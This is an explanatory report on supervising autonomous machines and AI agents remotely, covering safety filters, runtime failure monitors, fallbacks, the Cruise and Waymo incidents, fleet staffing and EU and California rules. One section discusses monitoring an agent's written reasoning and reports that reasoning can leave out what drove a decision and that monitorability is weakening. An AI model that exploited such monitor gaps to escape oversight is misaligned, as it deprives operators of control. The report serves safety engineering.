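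JPL's solution was to measure the rover's position better, by having the rover photograph its surroundings and match the images to a map made from orbit. On 264 earlier panoramas, 99 percent of the results were within 0.93 metres of the position that human specialists had found. JPL says in *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* that the rover can now be commanded to drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth.

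The matching runs on a commercial processor whose memory has deteriorated, so the rover runs the calculation at least twice and accepts the answer only if the results agree, normally to within 10 cm. In the first full use, in February 2026, one attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical positions. Comparing runs protects well against random memory errors, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the map, because every run uses the same map.

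### Changing unsafe commands

A safety filter intervenes earlier and more gently than a Simplex switch. It calculates which commands are currently safe and, if the agent's command isn't one of them, replaces it with the nearest safe command.

Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump, and the filter lets the water rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit. When the water is 30 cm below the limit, it may rise by 3 cm a minute, which is how fast the pump raises it at full speed. At 15 cm the filter cuts the pump to half speed, and it slows the pump further as the water gets closer to the limit. If the gauge may read up to 20 cm low, the filter has to treat a reading of 30 cm below the limit as 10 cm, so it allows only a third of full speed.

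The rule also depends on how often readings arrive. If the pump keeps the same speed for the five minutes between readings, the water rises by at most half the remaining distance to the limit. If one reading is lost, ten minutes pass and the water can reach the limit, and if two are lost, it can go over. The filter therefore has to reduce the flow when a reading is overdue, rather than let the last approved command stand.

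Filters interrupt the work less than a complete takeover, but they can hide an agent's bad decisions. If the agent requests full speed near the limit every night and the filter always corrects it, the level record looks good until the filter fails. Operators should log both the command the agent requested and the one the pump received, and investigate when the two often differ.

Both designs need a model of how commands change the machine's state. Such a model is easy to build for a tank and very hard to build for a robot that folds clothes or packs boxes. Engineers can't simply verify the robot's learned software instead, because deep neural networks are difficult to analyze with traditional formal methods (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Much recent research therefore looks for signs of failure while the robot is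 working.

### Detecting a failing robot policy

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images and other readings into movements. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), describes a detector that checks whether the overlapping plans agree. A policy that is working well should plan roughly the same movements each time. If it plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, it is probably about to fail.

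The detector samples many possible plans at each step, measures how much their distribution has changed since the last step, and adds up the changes. It raises an alarm when the total is higher than in about 95 percent of successful calibration runs. This limits false alarms on similar runs, though the limit depends on the number of calibration runs. With ten, as in the test on a real robot, no threshold of this kind can guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 11. The detector is not guaranteed to catch failures.

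A policy can also fail while behaving consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Agia's second detector sends video of the robot to a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to check whether the task is progressing. Agia tested both detectors on a robot pushing a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs without a false alarm | Average time to detect |
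|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of planned actions | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video check | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 s |

In simulated tasks where the robot mostly stalled or drifted, the consistency detector caught only 44 percent of failures on its own, but 93 percent when combined with the video model. When the work first appeared in 2024, the video model took 14 seconds on average to answer, and newer models may well do better.

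*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) relies on cameras alone. The researchers first trained their monitor on 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, then on a small number of recordings in which people had labelled each stage of the task and each failure. While the robot works, the monitor receives the task instruction and recent images from two or three cameras. About every 200 milliseconds, it can report the current stage, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete.

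In 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of them, and it finished the task in 35 trials. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. No false alarm triggered a recovery in either set. These results are promising, but the samples are small. Detecting 15 of 18 failures is compatible with a true detection rate from about 59 to 96 percent.

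The monitor also needs examples of failure, which are scarce. With 52 labelled recordings, it recognised the stage of the task better than the competing models but scored only 45.9 percent on a standard measure of failure detection, while the best competitor scored 59.4 percent. With 100 recordings it scored 72.0 percent, the highest score of any model tested. A company with few labelled failures could therefore have a monitor that tracks the robot's progress well but misses many of its mistakes.

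A third approach needs no cameras if something else measures the machine's state. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state a risk score. The score must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state it must not rise on average at the next step. If both conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is no higher than the starting score, so a machine that starts with a score of 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching one.

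Developers often learn such certificates from data, and the certificates can become invalid when conditions change. Cao and colleagues check for this continuously with a calculation that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each bet pays out if the risk score rises. If the certificate is valid, the bets make no profit on average and the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the certificate no longer holds. Unlike an ordinary statistical test, this one keeps its 5 percent false-alarm limit even though the monitor checks the result at every step.

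The size of the bets affects how often the alarm catches an invalid certificate. In the simplest version, the stake always equals the current risk score divided by the starting score, so the alarm sounds when the risk score reaches 20 times its starting value. Cao and colleagues instead increase the bets when the score has been rising recently and stop betting when it has been falling. On a simulated system with an invalid certificate, the alarm rate exceeded the allowed limit from 79 percent of starting states with their method and from 24 percent with the simple version. With a valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 percent.

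The monitor was also tested on a learned policy for a robot arm, with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm's brakes locked. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor, and in 19 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. It missed some failures because the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

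This result came from a setting that favours early alarms, which raises the formal limit on false alarms in that test from 10 percent to about 27 percent. With the limit kept at 10 percent, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. Stopping the robot also didn't help it complete its task, which it did in only 10 of the 180 runs with the monitor and 12 without it.

An alarm here means that the safety argument has failed, but the machine may not be in imminent danger. In one simulated test, 47 percent of runs raised an alarm and none of the runs became unsafe. The method also needs the machine's full state at every step. Cao and colleagues leave partly observed machines to future work, along with cases where a machine crosses a safety limit and returns between two readings. Both problems are common at sites with sparse telemetry.

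| Detector | What it needs while running | Dense camera data? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of planned actions | The policy's own plans | Only what the policy already uses | Confident mistakes |
| Video check | Video and a description of the task | Yes | Subtle or very fast errors |
| RoboMonitor | Two or three camera streams and the instruction | Yes | Failures unlike its labelled examples |
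| Barrier monitor | Full state at every step | No, if other sensors measure the state | Failures that develop very quickly |

RoboMonitor ran on a single graphics processor, so a remote site with power and space for one could analyse dense camera data locally and send only the verdict over the radio. But the supervisor would then have to trust one more automated judgement, unless the site also kept the images for someone to examine later.

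### Reading the agent's reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and some monitors read it. A supervisor might find a line such as "the level hasn't changed for an hour, but I will keep pumping", which would be a good reason to stop the pump. Small learned controllers, like the hotel's valve agent, don't write out their reasoning.

The agent's reasoning comes from the same model as its command, usually with the same readings as input. If the gauge reads 20 cm low, the reasoning will contain the same error. Claude's criticism of its own waypoints may have improved the Mars route, but it couldn't have revealed anything visible only in photographs Claude didn't have. The reasoning can also leave out what determined the model's choice.

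A warning sign in an agent's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence of danger than its absence is of safety. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's decisions are dangerous, and its reasoning shows a warning sign in 40 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the others. Finding a warning sign raises the probability of danger from 1 percent to 29 percent, while finding none lowers it only to 0.6 percent. If the reasoning becomes less revealing and shows a sign in only 10 percent of dangerous decisions, finding none barely lowers the probability, to 0.9 percent.

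The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. This work concerns general-purpose AI agents, not industrial controllers, but companies are building industrial agents on similar models. A safety case that depends on readable reasoning could therefore stop being valid with the next model update.

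Self-reports, such as "the tank is filling normally", have the same weakness, but operators can make them easier to check by requiring the agent to name the reading behind each statement and the time of that reading. Ordinary software can then compare the statement with the log. This catches invented and outdated readings, but not readings that were wrong when they arrived.

### Which signals are independent of the agent?

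A signal used to check the agent can depend on the agent itself. The agent may produce the signal, as with written reasoning, or be able to alter it. A separate program that checks the agent may also rely on the same faulty sensor or map.

| Signal | Can the agent produce or alter it? | Can one bad sensor or map mislead both? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and self-reports | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency of planned actions | Yes, it comes from the agent's own output | Yes |
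| Command log on a separate recorder | It determines the commands but can't change the record | Yes, for the readings in the log |
| Simulation, Simplex switch or safety filter | No, if it runs on separate equipment | Yes, unless it has its own data |
| Camera monitor | No, if it runs on separate equipment | Yes, if the agent uses the same cameras |
| Float switch, position sensor or meter with its own wiring | No | No, if the agent doesn't use it |

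Only the instruments in the last row are independent in both respects, though a power cut could still disable them. Two cheap instruments at the tank would cover most of what the command log leaves out. A current sensor on the pump's motor shows whether the motor is drawing power after a start command, and a float switch halfway up the tank shows whether water is arriving. Neither can show whether the agent's plan was good. Checking that still takes a simulation or a person, preferably with information the agent didn't have.

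## What should happen when the link or the remote staff fail?

Most of the checks described so far produce a verdict that someone has to receive and act on. If the radio fails or there are too few staff, the verdict may not reach anyone. The machine then has to respond on its own, and engineers have to decide in advance what it will do.

### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer is a countdown that restarts whenever a valid signal arrives. If no signal arrives before the countdown ends, the machine switches to a fallback response that its designers chose beforehand. At the remote water tank, for example, the control room could send a short signal every minute, and the pump's controller would stop the pump after a set number of minutes without one. The timer has to be at the tank because the control room can't send a stop command when the link is down.

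If the countdown is too short, the pump will stop needlessly. Suppose the radio loses one signal in ten at random. A countdown that ends at the third missed signal in a row would stop the pump about 1.3 times a day, while one that ends at the fifth would stop it about once every 11 weeks. But the water can rise 15 cm during the five-minute countdown and another 3 cm while the pump comes to rest. The countdown and the fallback together must take less time than the machine can safely run unsupervised.

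The signal must also stop when the control room's software freezes. If it comes from a small program that keeps running after the rest has frozen, the timer will never run out. Even a perfect signal shows only that the link works, not that anyone is free to help, so a machine that sends requests to people needs a second timer that starts with each request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described such a rule in a letter to a US senator. If no remote specialist responds to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

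Designers have five main fallbacks to choose from, and each can do harm in the wrong circumstances.

| Fallback | Suitable use | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pump that could overfill a tank | Vehicle in a busy traffic lane |
| Hold | Drone circling at a safe height | Fuel or battery runs low |
| Finish the current step | Robot arm putting down a heavy part | The step itself has become dangerous |
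| Return | Inspection drone flying back to its base | The route or the base is unusable |
| Continue under tighter limits | Tank filling to a lower maximum level | An undetected fault gets worse |

The wind and solar farms in Poland kept operating, without tighter limits, when they lost their link. A designer can also combine fallbacks. For example, the tank's controller might fill to no more than 2 metres for the first ten minutes without a signal, then stop the pump. Stopping still isn't safe indefinitely, because 2 metres of water lasts about 100 minutes if customers draw 0.033 m³ a second.

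### When stopping is dangerous

The usual fallback for driverless vehicles is the "minimal risk condition", but a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that reaches a safe condition by itself.

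Several companies say their cars will typically pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that this assumes the car can pull over without the help it requested.

An aircraft can't just stop when it loses its link, so designers of remotely piloted aircraft usually program a response in advance. For example, the aircraft may circle in case the link returns, then fly to a landing site. It has to stop circling while it still has enough energy for the rest of the route. If a drone has 30 minutes of battery left, needs 12 to get home and keeps 3 in reserve, it can circle for at most 15 minutes.

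In a chemical plant, some equipment has to keep running after the rest has stopped. Suppose a reactor's contents give off heat, are 30°C below a dangerous temperature, and would warm by 2°C a minute without cooling. Cutting power to the whole unit would stop the feed but also the cooling pump. The contents would then reach the dangerous temperature in less than 15 minutes, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. A safer fallback stops the feed and keeps the cooling and the stirrer running. Engineers therefore choose the position each valve takes if it loses power or its signal. For example, a spring might close the feed valve and open the cooling valve. At Three Mile Island, part of the core melted after the reactor had shut down, because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat.

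### Approved exits

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that industrial automation teams define approved exit states for autonomous robots. An exit state is the condition a robot should end up in when someone withdraws its authorization to act. Physical actions are not "atomic", which means that interrupting one doesn't restore the starting conditions the way cancelling a bank transfer halfway does. For example, a robot that stops halfway through lifting a drum is still holding it.

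Plants may already have some of these exits. Gill-Lakhowal lists PackML (standard operating states for packaging machines), ISA-88 (a standard for batch processes), valve positions and safety functions, and advises checking which actions they actually cover.

The proposal separates withdrawn authorization from a fault or a hazard, since a safe action can still be unauthorized. For example, a robot may be working properly and carrying a drum when its permit expires. Letting it put the drum down first would be better than an emergency stop, which might create a risk where there was none. A lost link could fall into either category, so a plant should decide beforehand whether losing contact also ends the robot's authorization.

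Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing authorization at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. Teams should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator and who approved the exit. Random tests are useful but can miss short dangerous periods. If stopping is dangerous during only 2 percent of a task, 100 random tests have a 13 percent chance of missing that period. It would be sensible to also test every change from one step to the next.

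An approved exit is right only if the machine has correctly identified its situation. After a collision in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi had two exits available, and its software chose the wrong one.

### How a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at 5th and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the two firms' timelines.

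| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and records a side impact | Not yet connected |
| 1.78 s | Stops | Not known to be connected |
| 1.83 s | Starts to pull over, dragging her | Not known to be connected |
| Within 5 s | Still pulling over | Connected, with slightly delayed video and sound |
| 5.8 s | Mismatch between wheel rotations triggers a stop | Connected |
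| 8.8 s | Comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on | Connected |
| 3 min | Stationary | Receive a 14-second video that leaves out the dragging |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software decided whether to pull over or stay still based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. It located the impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. At that moment the pedestrian was on the ground, too close for the lidar (laser distance sensors) to detect more than her raised leg. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact.

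The car was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was meant to end, but an error in its map of the lane's edge made the software keep searching for a place to stop.

The car's left camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because of a much cruder signal: its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others. Without that signal, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

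It is less certain how much the remote staff understood. They were contractors in Arizona, and nobody was watching the car continuously. According to notes a Cruise employee made about a week later, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and said "You could see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite establish this, because someone could have seen the car move without realising that a person was under it. Quinn Emanuel couldn't settle the question because one of the two declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Fortune (2024) also reported that, after the investigation, it was still unclear exactly what the remote team saw.

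What the remote team knew didn't reach the people who needed it. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco classed it as minor, based on the remote team's description. The first clear internal message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

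Faster remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, and should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car. Waiting would block traffic, and he suggests that earlier public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards clearing the lane quickly. But blocking traffic for half a minute is much better than moving a car that may have someone beneath it.

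Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the car still. The company estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles, so driving records alone were unlikely to reveal a fault that rare.

### A blackout and 1,593 stops

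On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait until someone replies. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog.

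In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic, because nobody had reviewed each one.

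San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the same event. That figure must count stops, since only 829 cars were there. SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4 percent. A single car in the wrong place can do a lot of harm, even though 63 retrievals are few compared with 7,000 successful crossings.

During a blackout in San Francisco, an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency staff first called Waymo's hotline about the car at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a crew would come. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that evening, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The blackout had raised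 the number of emergency calls to the city by about 40 percent, so Waymo's backlog took up dispatchers' time when they were already busier than usual.

Waymo said it had designed the confirmation requests for its early operations, out of caution, and hadn't yet adapted them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, the robotaxi safety specialist who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

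The timing partly supports him. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first few hours. But firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. This was only one car, but it was a warning more than three hours before the suspension. Suspending earlier would also have left more time to clear the streets. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped, probably because cars on their way to a depot still had to get through dark junctions. Some of Waymo's facilities had also lost power, a weakness of any fallback that sends machines back to base.

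*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) quoted experts who at first suspected that the cars had stalled because they lost their mobile connection. Smith suggested that the cars might instead have been rejecting the advice they received, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that Waymo declined in January to give regulators the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later. The backlog Waymo described fits Smith's suggestion about the queue better than a lost connection, but the published figures don't include how long each request waited.

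Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next blackout, but they would help much less in an earthquake, when cars might meet rubble, crowds and closed roads as well as dark signals. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), says regulators should now require some proof that the company would handle an earthquake properly.

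### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, each machine sends a request for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a person three minutes to handle. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour for 100 requests, enough to keep five people busy all the time.

Five people would not be enough in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and people who are always busy can't catch up after a cluster of requests. If requests arrive at random and vary in length as standard queueing formulas assume, the average wait is about 1 minute 45 seconds with six people and about 10 seconds with eight. A company with eight people on duty would seem well staffed on any ordinary day.

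If a blackout or a storm makes every machine send requests ten times as often, the load rises to 1,000 requests an hour. That would keep 50 people busy, but the eight on duty can handle only 160. After an hour, about 530 of the 1,000 machines are waiting for an answer, and a new request would wait more than three hours. Waiting machines don't send further requests, so if the event lasts long enough, the queue levels off at about 840 machines.

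The usual wait for help is therefore a poor guide to how a fleet will cope in an emergency. Averages over many machines are reassuring only if the machines need help independently, and a shared event makes them all need it at once. With the same eight people, the company could run only about 160 machines during such an event without the queue growing.

Few figures are available for real fleets. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took three minutes, 70 people could handle one request per car about every two hours. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is enough, because none of the seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned would disclose how often their vehicles need help. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give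 its ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity.

Keeping 50 people on duty for a rare event would be expensive. The company could instead call in trained staff when requests start to rise, though this helps only if they arrive before the queue gets long. It could also answer the most urgent requests first, such as those from cars blocking an ambulance. Smith noticed that some stranded Waymos were blocking others, so answering the car at the front first could free several behind it.

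A shared event is also easier to handle in one way, because many machines need the same answer. A person can establish once that a district has no power and send that information to every car there, as Waymo's new regional marking allows. But if that person is wrong, every car in the district gets the wrong information. A company could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to confirm any answer that goes to many machines.

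### Too many alarms and too little context

False alarms from monitors also take up staff time. The anomaly detector that raises 14.4 false alarms a day at one tank would raise 14,400 a day at 1,000 tanks, or ten a minute. At three minutes each, these would keep 30 people busy even when nothing was wrong. If the detector flagged 0.1 percent of normal readings instead of 1 percent, they would occupy only three people.

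Alarms often multiply during a real emergency, because one fault disturbs many measurements. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms at that rate, so a site should test its alarm system during a simulated major fault as well as during an ordinary week.

Even a person handling a single alarm needs time to understand the situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Drivers need less time, but how much varies widely. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. A time limit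 based on the average driver would be too short for the slowest ones.

Those drivers were already sitting in the car, whereas Waymo's remote staff do not watch cars continuously and so start each request without having seen what led up to it. Remote staff can also give wrong information. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

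Remote staff would understand a request sooner if the machine sent some recent history with it. The first clip Cruise's car sent to its remote team lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. At the tank, a request could include timestamped level readings from the last hour, the pump's motor current and the agent's next proposed command. A supervisor could then see at once that the level had stayed flat for 40 minutes with the pump running, which the message "high-level risk, please confirm" would not show.

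## What do current laws and official guidance require supervisors to see?

Remote staff need enough timely information to help a machine, and some governments now regulate what they must receive. The EU's rules for autonomous mobile machinery are the most demanding, but they apply only from 20 January 2027. California's rules for driverless vehicles are already binding. Guidance for industrial plants from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners is voluntary, and so is the international code for autonomous ships. None of these covers every machine that an AI agent might run, and most set no figure for how recent or accurate the information must be.

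### The EU's "complete and accurate view"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for the design of machines. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as a loader that drives itself around a quarry. "Where relevant", the machine must have a supervisory function that sends a remote supervisor information. This information must provide "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must alert the supervisor to dangers that require their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

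The same annex defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", which seems to conflict with the requirement for a complete view. The phrase most plausibly means that the function must always be active but the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. The loader's supervisor could do other work until an alert arrived, as long as a full and current view was available whenever they looked. Safety would then depend heavily on the alerts, because if the loader fails to detect a danger, it sends no alert and nobody may be looking at the screen.

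The requirements are less clear about what must happen when the link fails. On a strict reading, a function that can't deliver information is not active, so the loader has to stop at once. On a looser reading, the function is active as long as it is switched on, and lost connections fall under section 1.2.6, which requires only that they don't lead to a hazardous situation. The strict reading is safer, but it would stop the loader at every brief dropout, because section 3.2.4 has no grace period. At 5 metres a second, the loader travels 10 metres during a two-second gap and 150 metres during a 30-second one. A manufacturer could defend letting it drive through the shorter gap in an empty part of the quarry, but would struggle to defend the longer one.

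The wording on remote orders is also awkward. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. Taken literally, the section allows these orders only while both the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area and the machine's protective devices are working. A supervisor whose camera feed had frozen would not be allowed to order a stop, which is surely not what the drafters intended. The condition makes sense for starting and moving. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the machine stop automatically when the camera feed fails.

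No set of sensors gives a literally complete view. The annex's general principles allow for this. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the machine must come as close to it as possible. The regulation also requires an autonomous machine to work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles itself, or do both, so preventing collisions doesn't depend on the supervisor.

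Section 3.2.4 sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. It applies only to mobile machinery, so it doesn't cover the pump at the remote water tank, which stays in one place. The regulation also excludes most road vehicles, ships, aircraft and trains. Its general requirements would still apply to a new pump. If an overflow could injure someone, then under section 1.2.6 the pump can't depend on the radio alone to shut off.

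### Lost signals and safety records

Under section 3.3.3 of the regulation, remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time". The last condition works as a watchdog timer. The regulation doesn't set the time, so in practice the manufacturer has to choose it and justify it in the risk assessment. A machine moving at 2 metres a second travels 1 metre before a half-second timer runs out and 10 metres before a five-second one does.

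Stopping can itself be dangerous, and the annex partly addresses this. A machine that loses power or its connection must not drop anything it is holding, such as a drum it is halfway through lifting. Its protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command.

Section 1.2.1 adds two duties to keep records. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must be available for five years after each upload. In machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", software-based safety systems must record data about safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year.

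Both duties serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements. They don't entitle an accident investigator or a neighbour to see the records. The second duty covers only safety systems. If the tank's agent only ran the pump and a separate float switch provided the protection, the duty wouldn't cover the agent's ordinary commands, and an operator who wanted to know why the tank overflowed would have to log them voluntarily. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is uncertain whether the duty covers a network that stopped learning before installation.

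One requirement comes close to regulating what an agent tells its operators. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. This would help a supervisor notice a bad plan, but not a wrong reading.

### When the EU rules start to apply

The regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Machines put on the market before then can remain on sale and in use if they comply with the old directive. An operator who adds an AI agent to an old machine takes on a manufacturer's duties only if the addition is a "substantial modification". Roughly, the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and require either new protective devices that alter the existing safety controls or new measures for stability or strength. Many retrofitted agents might not meet this definition, even if they make the machine harder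 to predict.

National authorities can require a manufacturer to correct an unsafe machine, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Each country sets its own penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious violations.

The rules specific to AI will come later. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was due to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation to AI that performs safety functions in machines. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, so only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

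These delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic logging, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Human oversight is the most relevant here because it requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and detect anomalies in how it works. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety rules in Europe, describes the change as reorganising the duties without abolishing them, and adds that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

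Many agents may not be covered by the new requirements at all. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, an AI system intended solely for performance optimisation or automation does not fulfil a safety function. An agent sold to reduce a pump's energy use would probably fit that description, even though a bad command from it could flood a building. A different part of the AI Act lists AI safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk. The requirements for those systems apply directly from 2 December 2027, so an AI cut-off at a public water tank could fall under the Act even though machinery is no longer directly within its scope.

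### California's safety case

California's rules for driverless vehicles changed on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant update since the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules do not change the separate requirements that the state's utilities regulator sets for robotaxi companies.

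To get a permit, a company must describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires this description to include:

- what triggers a request for remote assistance, and the response times
- what data the remote assistant receives, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and how it helps them understand the situation
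- the average and maximum latency (delay) between vehicle and assistant
- the tests that show operations are robust at those latencies

The rules set no limit on latency, but they require a company to measure it and consider its effects, which is more than the EU requires of a quarry loader's manufacturer. Asking for the maximum as well as the average is sensible. If the average delay is 0.2 seconds and the maximum is 2 seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves 3 metres during the average delay and 30 metres during the longest.

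A maximum delay is hard to interpret because some messages never arrive. A company that counted only the messages it received could truthfully report a maximum of 2 seconds for a link that sometimes dropped out for a minute. The DMV could fix this by also asking for the longest period without a usable picture.

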